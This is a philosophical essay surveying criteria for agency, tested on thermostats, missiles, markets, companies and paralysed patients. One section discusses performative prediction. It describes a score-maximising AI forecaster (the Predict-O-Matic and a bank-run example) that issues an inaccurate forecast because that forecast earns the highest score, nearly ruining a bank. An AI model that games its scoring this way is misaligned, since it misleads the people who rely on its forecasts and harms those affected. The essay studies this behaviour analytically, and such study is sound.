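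However, Brown and Jones agree that Ella is an agent and disagree about what she thinks. Both predict her behavior far better by treating her as an agent than by guessing. The example therefore supports some dependence on the observer, but it doesn't show that two careful observers could disagree about whether Ella is an agent or a mere system.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, draws a stronger conclusion from Dennett, that no fact independent of an observer settles whether something is an agent. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah objects that the stance by itself doesn't explain why a system that has been predictable so far should remain so in new circumstances. jbkjr agrees that this requires further assumptions about how the system works. Another reader mentions a metal ball that seems to have goals because a magnet controls it. Someone who saw only the ball's path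 could easily credit the ball with those goals.

### The machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that even perfect behaviour isn't enough. His example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

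Block's imagined machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his games is no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

Block's example is about intelligence, but it also matters for agency. He extends the example to a robot that looks up its response to every possible sequence of sensations. Such a robot could pass every behavioural test of adaptation, including those for the mouse and the rats, without comparing the results of two actions.

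*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its internal processes. Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the person typing had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason not to suspect a fluent speaker of using such a list, but it doesn't answer Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be possible. Small lookup tables are also common, for instance in telephone menus.

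If one judge has seen only the robot's behaviour and another has found the table, they may reach opposite verdicts. But they disagree because they have different evidence, and the first judge should change her mind when she sees the table, if she agrees that an agent has to compare possible actions.

### Calculating the probability of an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" responds to its inputs by some rule, and an "agent" acts so as to achieve a goal. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

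P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. Each hypothesis averages over many possibilities, because the observer doesn't know the device's rule, the agent's goal or how often the agent makes mistakes.

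In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of this path was about 12 in a million on the agent hypothesis and 13 in a billion on the device hypothesis, so

P(agent | path) = 0.000012 / (0.000012 + 0.000000013) ≈ 0.999

A triangle that ran in circles was judged to be a device. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, but was still judged to be an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

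Orseau and colleagues call these probabilities subjective because they depend on the observer's prior assumptions. The triangle's path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device. An observer who initially thought that only one such triangle in 1,000 was an agent would therefore put the probability that this one is an agent at about 49 per cent, and might reasonably call it a device.

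The verdict also depends on what goals the judge thinks an agent can have. In another trial, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. This path is about 700 trillion times more probable for an agent than for a device if agents can change their goals, but about a trillion times more probable for a device if they have to keep the same goal.

The method can also give a confident answer when neither hypothesis predicts well. It gave a probability of 0.92 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although both hypotheses predicted its moves badly. Another problem arises if any computer program can count as a device, because some programs plan how to reach goals. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watch it. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that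 take a long time to run, which limits this problem but adds another choice for whoever is judging.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, the method can't work when there are very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, even a hypothesis that predicts the choice with certainty does only twice as well as a coin toss. Second, the method uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. Orseau and colleagues could reply that "stay put" is a very simple rule for a device, which should favour the device hypothesis if we watch the rock for long enough. But when a goal and a simple reaction predict the same behaviour, as they may with a thermostat, we have to change the circumstances to distinguish them, because more watching won't help.

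### Every system fits some goal

Another approach is to ask whether a system is consistent with being a rational agent, instead of comparing how well two hypotheses predict it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) does this for a system's internal states. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system responds to its inputs, and allow those responses to be random.

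In this framework, an observer imagines an environment for the system, which need not resemble its real one, and decides what would count as success there. If no other behaviour would be more likely than the system's to succeed at least once, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that success.

Every system passes this test, because an observer can imagine an environment where success is impossible and all behaviours are therefore equally good. A stricter test would require the system's behaviour to be the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that can pass this stricter test are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. For any such system, an observer can imagine an environment where a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A system that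 goes left or right at random can't pass, because if mixing the two is best, always going left is just as good.

The stricter test therefore admits a clock and excludes anything that ever acts at random. Limits on memory change this result. A driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit, but can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which works one time in four.

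Even when behaviour is consistent with a goal, it may not reveal what the system believes. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Nine times in ten it succeeds at the first step and enters room X, and otherwise it enters room Y, which looks the same. To succeed at the second step, it must take action A in room X or action B in room Y. The agent should always choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet. Its behaviour fits both one observer's view that it wrongly believes it is in room Y and another's view that it knows it is probably in room X but no longer cares what happens there.

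McGregor and colleagues say their result challenges methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it shows that agents' behaviour need not have any special feature. This challenge seems answerable, since Orseau and colleagues test how well a few simple goals predict behaviour, not whether some goal fits it. A goal of doing exactly what the system does is no shorter than a full description of its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues also accept that some attributions are more useful than others, but their framework can't yet rank them.

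### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four conditions and argue that each requires such a choice.

The first condition is a boundary, which can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that whether a stick in someone's hand counts as part of the person depends on what they are doing with it. In a learning program, one could count the whole neural network as part of the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is best for the agent.

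The second condition is that the system be the source of its action. A bird that flaps its wings seems to meet this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on the experimental method of Kenton and colleagues. Its results depend on which variables the investigator includes, so it may identify an agent with one set of variables but not with another.

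The third condition is a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues support this premise with a result from research on inferring goals from behaviour. If the reward is zero whatever the system does, its total reward is

0 + 0 + 0 + ... = 0

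for every possible behaviour. No behaviour can do better than any other, so they are all optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere fits anything the system does. To prefer another goal, we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

The last condition is adaptation. A program with a fixed rule might turn left at a red light and right at a green one. It adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if adapting means changing the rule. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a choice because each of its conditions does. They argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

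### Is the choice arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the fact that someone has to make them. "Arbitrary" could mean that the definition of agency doesn't determine the choice, or that no option is better than another. Their examples support the first claim much better than the second.

Choosing a boundary partly means choosing which thing to ask about. A woman weighs more with her walking stick than without it, but that doesn't make weight relative. Likewise, agency isn't relative just because she is an agent and her stick isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The two judges may also be using "adaptation" in different senses. Once they say which they mean, they can agree that the program responds to the lights and that its rule stays the same.

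The choice of variables is a more serious problem, but some choices are worse than others. If an investigator leaves out the position of the cheese, she can't discover that a mouse is looking for it, and her result doesn't count against that of someone who recorded the position. Abel and colleagues show at most that reasonable choices sometimes lead to different verdicts. In many other cases, all reasonable choices may still lead to the same one.

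The premise about goals is the most persuasive, because behaviour alone never proves that a system has one particular goal. But some goals predict the behaviour far better than others. If a mouse chooses the side with the cheese 20 times in a row, it could still have a reward of zero, meaning that it doesn't care which side it chooses. But if it picks at random whenever its options are equally good, the chance of those 20 choices is about one in a million. A desire for cheese makes them far more likely. Preferring simple and predictive explanations is itself a choice, but people make the same choice in every other science.

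Barandiaran and colleagues oppose the whole argument. They think some systems fix their own boundary and norms, and that if only observers could do this, each observer would need another observer to mark it off. A bacterium dies if its membrane breaks, however anyone describes it. This is a good reason to deny that all norms come from observers, but a biologist still has to decide whether self-maintenance is the norm that matters for agency, and which changes count as the bacterium's own doing.

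Dennett takes a position between these two. We are free to adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but how well it works is objective. Abel and colleagues leave room for this view by suggesting that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing a frame. Dennett's view seems the best of the three for classifying an unfamiliar system, provided that the predictions include what the system will do when its circumstances change. Two judges can still disagree without either being wrong, since one may accept more errors in return for a quicker prediction. Such disagreement should mostly concern borderline cases like the thermostat, because treating a person as a mere device would make nearly everyone's predictions much worse.

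### What to write down before judging

The advice to choose a boundary before testing applies to the other choices as well. The table returns to the robot vacuum cleaner.

| What to write down | Possible entry | What a different entry could change |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and period | The machine without its dock, over one week | Whether a map stored elsewhere belongs to it |
| Evidence | Its movements and its program | Someone who sees only the movements can't rule out a lookup table |
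| Rival explanation | It turns whenever it hits something | A more complicated reaction might predict its path as well as a goal does |
| Possible goals | Cleaning the floor and returning to the dock, with switches allowed | Without switches, its path may look aimless |
| Starting odds | Agent and device equally likely | A sceptic would need more evidence |
| What counts as adapting | Finding a new route when the furniture moves | It may fail if adapting means changing its program |
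| Purpose | Predicting where it will go next | Deciding who pays for a broken vase may need a stricter standard |

As with the boundary, the judge should try other entries that a sensible critic would defend, and name any that change the verdict. For example, the cleaner may qualify as an agent only if finding a new route counts as adaptation. Two judges who fill in the table differently may reach different verdicts and both be right, but if their tables are identical and their verdicts still differ, either an entry is too vague or one of them has made a mistake.

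## Cases the criteria get wrong

A thermostat is a useful test for a definition of agency because it is about the simplest device that seems to aim at anything. If we draw the boundary around the casing on the wall, leaving out the boiler and the people who turn the dial, the thermostat is embedded on the weak reading but not on the strong one, since it can't replace a worn switch. It behaves as if it had a predictive model, the second of the four grades of prediction, but it doesn't compare the results of different actions. Its influence is large, because it keeps a room near 20 degrees on a winter night when the temperature would otherwise fall to 8.

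The thermostat fails the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Designers who knew about the change would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only if we include the process that created it.

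The AI textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* calls a thermostat an agent with built-in preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, although the thermostat arguably doesn't know that it has them. The textbook uses "agent" very broadly, for everything from thermostats to "society itself", and lets the modeller decide whether to treat a dog as having goals or as part of the surroundings. This is similar to Russell and Norvig's use of "agent" as a tool for analysis, so it hardly conflicts with a stricter answer to a different question.

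Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude the thermostat at the first step, because people decide what counts as part of it and what temperature it should keep. The standard theory of action also excludes it, unless we ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing whenever that helps us predict its behaviour. The thermostat fails Axio's second criterion if a model has to compare actions, and the third if intentional influence requires adaptation. Excluding it seems right, but a better heating system can pass both tests by comparing actions and adapting.

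### A heating controller that plans ahead

Suppose a controller receives a weather forecast each evening and decides when to heat the house. Heating overnight on cheap electricity costs £2. Waiting until morning costs £1 after a mild night and £5 after a frost. (These figures are invented.) If p is the probability of frost, waiting costs on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 5 = 1 + 4p

pounds, so heating overnight is cheaper if p is above 0.25. When the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of frost, waiting would cost £3.40 on average, and the controller heats overnight. If an experimenter changes the forecast to 10 per cent, waiting would cost only £1.40, and the controller waits. Its predictions about two possible actions decide which one it takes, so it reaches the highest grade of prediction.

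Whether the controller passes the adaptation test depends on its design. If an engineer fixed its model of the house at the factory, it will respond to a machine that cools the house as badly as the thermostat does. But a version that keeps estimating the effects of its commands from the temperature record will detect within a few days that "on" now cools the house, and change its schedule. This learning version meets all three of Axio's criteria on the weak reading of embeddedness, without any help from its designers.

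Many people will still feel that the controller isn't an agent, partly because its goal comes from the householder. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have norms of its own, and nothing happens to the controller if the house is cold. However, an employee can pursue a goal that somebody else has set, and nobody chooses to like sugar. A critic can reply that the employee has her own reasons for accepting the goal, such as her wages, and the controller has none. This difference is real but seems to concern how independent an agent is, not whether it acts at all.

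Another option is to make the definition more demanding. Kenton and colleagues mention an account by Ngo that requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. The self-awareness requirement would exclude the controller, but it would probably exclude rats too.

It seems better to call the learning controller a very limited agent than a false positive, because it picks an action based on what it predicts and revises that choice when the effects of its actions change. Calling it an agent doesn't mean it is to blame if the house is cold.

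### Systems that steer without looking ahead

A homing missile is a more convincing false positive. Many missiles turn at a rate proportional to how fast the direction of the target is changing. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and target are on a collision course. The missile therefore heads for where the target will be, like the cat chasing a mouse in the 1943 classification, but it doesn't need to represent that place. It is persistent and plastic, and it can greatly influence outcomes. But if a mechanic connects the steering fins the wrong way round, every correction increases the error, and an ordinary missile cannot detect this before it misses. Some flight controllers can compensate for damaged control surfaces, and a missile with one of these would have a stronger claim to be an agent.

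Natural selection shapes outcomes on a far larger scale, and it passes a version of the adaptation test. If a trait stops helping organisms reproduce, later generations tend to lose it, as when Mitchell's bacteria stopped preparing for maltose that never came. But selection has no clear boundary. It also doesn't forecast anything, so a mutation's usefulness fifty generations from now doesn't help it spread today.

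It is also hard to say what selection would be aiming at. A case the biologist W. D. Hamilton described in 1967 fits neither of the usual suggestions, well-adapted organisms and thriving populations. Suppose a mutation on the Y chromosome of an insect causes males to father only sons. The mutant chromosome spreads because it reaches all of a male's offspring instead of half, and the population can die out for lack of females. Selection most clearly fails the requirement to predict, which is a good reason to keep that requirement.

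Markets make predictions, at least in the sense that their prices carry information about the future. On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a dollar if some event happens, so a price of 78 cents suggests a probability of about 78 per cent. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes how a fake poll affected one such market. The poll put the singer Kid Rock four points ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, and the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70.

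A market can also influence the events it predicts. Someone who can cause an unlikely event can bet on it cheaply and then bring it about, which is one reason for laws against insider trading. But the aim belongs to the trader. For every buyer who gains if the event happens, there is a seller who loses, so it is hard to name an outcome the market as a whole is directed at. An investigator who records only prices and events may think the market adapts as a unit, but she will find many agents adapting separately if she also records what each trader does.

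The immune system is harder to classify. After an infection, the body keeps some of the cells that recognised the invader, and these respond faster if it returns. They carry information about a danger that may come back, which is the lowest grade of prediction. The system also adapts, because the cells whose antibodies bind best to an invader multiply most. But in someone with hay fever, it keeps attacking pollen even though this does only harm. It adjusts much more reliably to how well its antibodies bind than to whether the binding helps the body.

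We could instead treat the response as something the whole body does. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) suggests that unconscious processes in the body are actions of the organism, whose goal is survival, while writing a book is an action of the person. This avoids putting a second agent inside the first, but it makes digestion an action too. Anyone who wants to distinguish action from the body's other useful processes should probably reject it.

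### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Partial Agency*, a series of posts by Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2019), includes a story about a machine called Predict-O-Matic. Its makers want only accurate forecasts, but people act on those forecasts. If it forecasts that shares will rise, investors buy them and the shares rise. The story raises the worry that such a machine could steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, although nobody built it to do so.

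A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the summer of 2014, one projection put Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. *Real-Life Examples* reports that people later credited the projection with helping to trigger the international response that averted this outcome. Such forecasts clearly influence outcomes, but whether that influence is intentional depends on how the forecaster chooses them.

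Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that makes the difference exact. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The same bank can therefore be fairly safe or almost doomed, depending on which of these forecasts the newspaper prints.

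One kind of forecaster only revises its forecast to match what it has observed. If it starts by forecasting a 50 per cent chance of a bank run, runs happen 47.6 per cent of the time, so it lowers the forecast and keeps lowering it until it settles near 10 per cent. If it starts at 70 per cent, runs happen 71.8 per cent of the time, and the forecast drifts up to 90 per cent. The starting forecast determines whether runs become rare or common, but nothing selects it for that effect.

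Another kind looks for the forecast with the best expected score. If q is the real probability, a common scoring rule, the quadratic score, gives on average

score = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − [p² + (1 − p)²]

If forecasts don't affect events, q is fixed and the best choice is to report it honestly, with p = q. But here q depends on p:

- A forecast of 10 per cent is accurate and scores 0.82.
- A forecast of 60 per cent is accurate and scores 0.52.
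- A forecast of 90 per cent is accurate and scores 0.82.
- A forecast of 100 per cent makes the real probability 94.6 per cent and scores 0.892.

The forecaster that maximises its score will therefore announce that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate and nearly ruins the bank, but it scores highest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at the edge of the possible range. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For questions with two possible answers, they show that scoring rules can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove this is impossible for questions with more than two answers.

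An experimenter can tell these forecasters apart by sealing their forecasts in envelopes while bank runs continue at the same rate. The one that maximises its score will now report 94.6 per cent instead of certainty, because exaggerating no longer raises its score. The one that revises its forecasts will keep matching the rate it observes, whether or not anyone reads them. Its influence is accidental because it responds to events but not to its own power over them.

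This test doesn't depend on whether the forecaster recognises itself. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a version whose model of the world includes a machine called the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify that machine as itself. The machine is still part of the world and affects it.

Asking a different question can sometimes remove a forecast's influence on the outcome it predicts. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose making forecasts conditional on variables that separate the forecast from the outcome. For instance, if the newspaper's forecasts affect the bank only through withdrawals, it could forecast the chance that the bank fails given how much money people withdraw. But they show that the usual scoring rules still fail to reward correct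 forecasts. A system asked only for predictions may therefore still be an agent.

### People whose efforts change nothing

The searchers for the Holy Grail were agents, yet they fail Axio's third criterion if the only outcome that counts is finding it. The simplest way to include them is to count smaller outcomes, such as riding to the next castle, which a knight can do even if he can't find the Grail.

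A definition that requires an agent to influence outcomes excludes someone whose efforts all fail, even efforts as small as raising a hand. In a case William James discussed in 1890, a patient who has lost the feeling in his arm closes his eyes and tries to raise his hand while somebody holds it down. When he opens his eyes, he is astonished to find that it hasn't moved. He has surely tried to raise it, and he would have succeeded if nobody had been holding it. Excluding him because somebody held his hand down makes agency depend too much on luck.

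A fully paralysed person cannot carry out any intention to move, but she may still act in her mind, for instance by deciding what to think about next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why some philosophers doubt even this. On the standard theory, thinking a particular thought is an intentional action only if one intended to think it, but to have that intention, one would apparently need to have the thought already. Galen Strawson concludes that thoughts are hardly ever actions. Alfred Mele replies that making a decision requires only an intention to settle the question, not an intention to settle it in a particular way. His reply is convincing, because people do sit down to make up their minds without knowing what they will decide.

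Experiments can sometimes detect this kind of agency. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Brain scans showed different activity for the two tasks, as in healthy volunteers. A test of her outward behavior alone would have missed this. The scanner only detected her ability to respond, which suggests that she was already an agent before anyone could observe her influence.

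Deliberate omissions cause a different problem, because the agent's influence depends on the baseline. Suppose a prison guard sees an escape and keeps quiet, so the prisoner has a 90% chance of getting away instead of 10%. She has no influence if the baseline is a guard who does nothing, but a great deal if it is a guard who does her job. The adaptation test can show that she means to let the prisoner go. If silence set off the alarm and pressing a button kept it off, she would press the button, whereas a sleeping guard would not.

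### Acts with nothing further in view

In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people do many things intentionally but for no reason. They ruffle a child's hair from affection, jump for joy, or gouge the eyes out of a photograph of someone they hate. She called these acts arational, meaning that no belief about what they will achieve explains them, though they aren't necessarily irrational. If Hursthouse is right, the standard theory excludes some ordinary human actions.

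Müller and Wong, in *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, list four features that philosophers usually expect of an action. The person can control it, does it as a means to some end, is aware of doing it, and does it in light of something that seems to favour it. Running away from danger has all four. A person who recoils from a sudden noise can't control the movement, and although it protects the body, the person isn't pursuing protection. Ruffling hair is the difficult case, because the person controls it and is aware of it but seems to have no further end.

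Hursthouse argues that somebody can jump for joy without wanting to express a feeling or get pleasure. Michael Smith defends the standard theory by saying that a person who jumps for joy wants to jump and believes that moving in a certain way is jumping. This is true but explains very little, since we still want to know why she wanted to jump. Peter Goldie adds that someone who attacks a photograph may be satisfying in imagination a desire to attack the person. This helps explain the attack on the photograph, but it is hard to think of a hidden desire that ruffling hair would satisfy. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* argues that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions, and that emotions explain these actions independently.

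Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, suggests more promisingly that people do such things for their own sake, to do justice to a situation. He and his brothers decided to carry their grandfather's coffin instead of leaving it to the undertaker's staff. They cared about their mother's wishes and about custom, but he thinks these don't fully explain the choice. Carrying the coffin was a fitting way to honour their grandfather, not a means to anything else. On this view, a gesture can succeed or fail because it can be more or less adequate to what it expresses.

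Axio's third criterion should allow the act itself to count as an outcome. A mother who reaches out to ruffle her son's hair and finds him wearing a cycle helmet may squeeze his shoulder instead. She changes her movement because the original one would no longer do what she wanted, so she passes the adaptation test even though she has no further result in mind.

The same applies to acts of duty. A witness may tell the truth because she thinks she ought to, even though she is sure nobody will believe her. She would give the same evidence whatever its effect on the verdict, so if we look only at verdicts, she seems no more responsive than a rock. But she will change her answer if she learns that an interpreter has swapped the words for "yes" and "no", because her aim is to tell the truth.

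If we count acts as outcomes, anything can have the goal of doing exactly what it does, like the broken thermostat whose supposed goal is to set the room to 20 degrees. To avoid this, we should count an act as its own goal only if the system would use different movements to perform it when circumstances change. Unlike the broken thermostat, the mother and the witness meet this condition.

A driver may follow her usual route to the office out of habit on a Saturday when she meant to go to the shops. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, describes habitual action as repeated and automatic but still under the agent's control. The driver doesn't deliberate, but she can turn round as soon as she notices. A facial tic is also repeated and automatic, but the person usually can't stop it so easily. Defenders of the standard theory add that intentions can call on ready-made patterns of movement,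 so a skilled driver needs no separate intention for each turn of the wheel. A short test of one turning might wrongly class the driver as a non-agent, so the test has to last long enough for her to notice the mistake.

### Minds that can only watch

Galen Strawson's 1994 book *Mental Reality* describes imaginary creatures called the Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and hopes, and one of them may long for the rain to stop. But they are by nature unable to do anything about it, and they have no disposition to act.

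Strawson uses the Weather Watchers, imagined creatures that care about the weather but have no disposition to act, against the view that wanting something is just being disposed to act to get it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks this argument succeeds, though he questions Strawson's own claim that wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action. A critic could insist that a state which never disposes a creature to act isn't really a desire, but that seems hard to maintain about a creature that dreads a storm and feels relieved when it passes.

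If the Weather Watchers are possible, having a mind isn't enough to make something an agent. They are part of their world and may forecast its weather very well, but they can't act, so they have no results of their own actions to predict and they influence nothing. Axio's criteria exclude them, which seems correct. Their exclusion doesn't mean they don't matter, since a creature that can dread a storm can presumably suffer.

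The paralysed woman differs from the Weather Watchers because something blocks the actions she would otherwise perform. If surgeons repaired the damage, she could carry out her intentions at once. A Weather Watcher has no such intentions, so giving it arms would not be enough to make it act. It isn't an agent if its thoughts simply come to it, as sensations do. But if it can decide to count the clouds, and then count them, Mele's argument applies and it is an agent in its thoughts.

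### Companies and other groups

Philosophers dispute whether a company can be an agent, partly because its employees already are agents. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and acts on both. They apply this definition first to a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, and then to organisations.

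An example close to one of theirs shows why the group may need separate treatment. Three directors must decide whether to buy a safety device. The company's rule is to buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it. Each director doubts a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose buying it. But each claim is accepted by two of the three directors. If they vote on the claims one at a time and the company follows its rule, it will buy a device that every director opposes buying.

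To predict this purchase, we have to know the company's procedure as well as the directors' opinions about buying. The directors adopted that procedure and people sign every cheque, as a sceptic can point out, but a person's decisions also depend on parts that don't make those decisions. It is more useful to ask whether the company's policy persists, and adapts to new conditions, as its members come and go.

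Tomczyk argues that the standard theory can't establish that groups are agents, because it reserves intentions for beings with minds and language. She thinks the account of Barandiaran and colleagues can, because it doesn't require an agent to be alive or have a mind. List and Pettit would reject her claim about the standard theory, since they define beliefs and desires by their function.

The main difficulty for Tomczyk's own argument is the requirement that an agent produce and maintain itself. John Mingers objects that a company doesn't produce its employees, who can leave and may belong to several groups at once. Niklas Luhmann answered that social systems consist of communications instead of people, and that each communication gives rise to others. Mingers replies that this doesn't explain how people produce communications. His objection seems sound, because a company whose staff all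 resigned would soon stop communicating.

Tomczyk also discusses the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, which makes people wait their turn though no one person in it has that power. She accepts that it is hard to say what goal a queue has. The example therefore shows that a group can influence its members, but this isn't enough to make the group an agent. An intentionally formed group is a better candidate for agency because its members create it to pursue a goal, and its rules shape what they do.

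It is easy to create a group agent by redrawing the system's boundary. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a kitten warmed by its mother isn't acting. Fred Cummins notes that if we treat the two animals as one system, the movement that brings them together comes from inside it, and the family may qualify as an agent. But as with the vacuum cleaner and its household, the larger system meets the criteria mainly because it already includes an agent. Tomczyk concedes that a group's living members allow it to meet two of the three conditions.

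A group should therefore have to meet a further condition, such as having a policy that doesn't simply follow from its members' separate wishes. The company with the safety device meets this condition, but a queue or a crowd leaving a stadium usually doesn't.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the most plausible entry for each case. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the two readings of embeddedness, and the fifth column shows the result of the adaptation test.

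| Case | Embeddedness | Prediction | Influence on outcomes | Would it adapt? | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Weak | Behaves as if it had a model | Large | No, unless we include its designers | It neither compares actions nor adapts |
| Controller that plans and learns | Weak | Uses a model | Large | Yes | Whether a goal from outside is enough |
| Homing missile | Weak | Behaves as if it had a model | Large | Usually not | It can't learn that its fins are reversed |
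| Natural selection | No clear boundary | None | Large | Populations do, over generations | It doesn't look ahead |
| Market | Depends on whether traders are included | Prices carry information | Large | Its traders do | It has no clear aim of its own |
| Immune system | Part of a body that maintains itself | Carries information about past invaders | Large | Partly | Whether the body is the real agent |
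| Forecaster that revises | Weak | Predicts events, but not its own effects | Sometimes large | Not to its own effects | Its influence is accidental |
| Forecaster that maximises its score | Weak | Uses a model | Sometimes large | Yes | It chooses forecasts for their effects |
| Company | Weak; strong is disputed | Uses models through its staff | Large | Often | Whether its policy is more than its members' wishes |
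| Fully paralysed person | Strong | Uses a model | None through movement | Yes, in thought | Whether mental action or a blocked capacity is enough |
| Mother ruffling her son's hair | Strong | Can use a model | Small | Yes | Whether an act can be its own goal |
| Weather Watcher | Strong, if it is a living thing | Predicts weather, but has no actions to compare | None | No | It has no capacity to act |

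### Four ways to repair the definition

The simplest policy is to require all three criteria. Each excludes something the others might let in: prediction excludes natural selection, influence excludes the Weather Watchers, and intention excludes the forecaster that only matches past events. But if we measure influence by what a system actually achieves, this policy also excludes the patient whose arm somebody holds down. It also forces a yes or no in every borderline case, so a tiny improvement to a heating controller could change it from a mere device into an agent.

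A scale avoids such sudden changes and suits prediction, influence and adaptation, which all vary in amount. Tomczyk reports that some supporters of the self-maintenance view think autonomy comes in degrees, while Ezequiel Di Paolo treats self-production as all or nothing and only adaptivity as a matter of degree. A cell membrane can indeed fail completely, even if some cells cope better than others.

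Combining the criteria into one score can rate a thermostat as highly as a person, or higher. If a thermostat scores 10 out of 10 for embeddedness, 1 for prediction and 9 for influence, and a fully paralysed person scores 10, 10 and 0, both average 6.7. If we multiply the scores instead, so that a zero on any criterion counts as failure, the thermostat gets 90 and the person gets 0. We could choose weights that put the person first, but we would be choosing them to fit a judgment we had already made.

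A profile keeps the scores separate. It would show that the thermostat has a large influence but hardly predicts, whereas the paralysed person predicts well and can't move. This loses no information, and people who disagree about the verdict can see which score they disagree about. But a profile can become unwieldy. The notes in *Comparison of terms related to agency* list more than a dozen things to check, including whether a system searches through possible answers and how well it copes with a new environment, as well as test cases from plants to chess programs. A court or an engineer also can't decide what to do from a profile alone, so somebody still has to set a threshold for their purpose.

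The remaining fix is to define an agent by what it can do rather than what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Under this definition, people who are asleep, people whose efforts fail, and a planning controller during a power cut all count as agents. Whether something meets the third criterion also no longer depends on luck.

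Almost anything has some capacity if we are allowed to change it enough, so we need to limit the changes. An engineer could turn a thermostat into a planning controller by replacing its circuits, for example. A reasonable rule is that we may remove obstacles and restore connections, but not add new aims or new ways of choosing. Under this rule, we may free the patient's arm or repair the paralysed woman's nerves, but not replace the thermostat's circuits or give a Weather Watcher the ability to form intentions.

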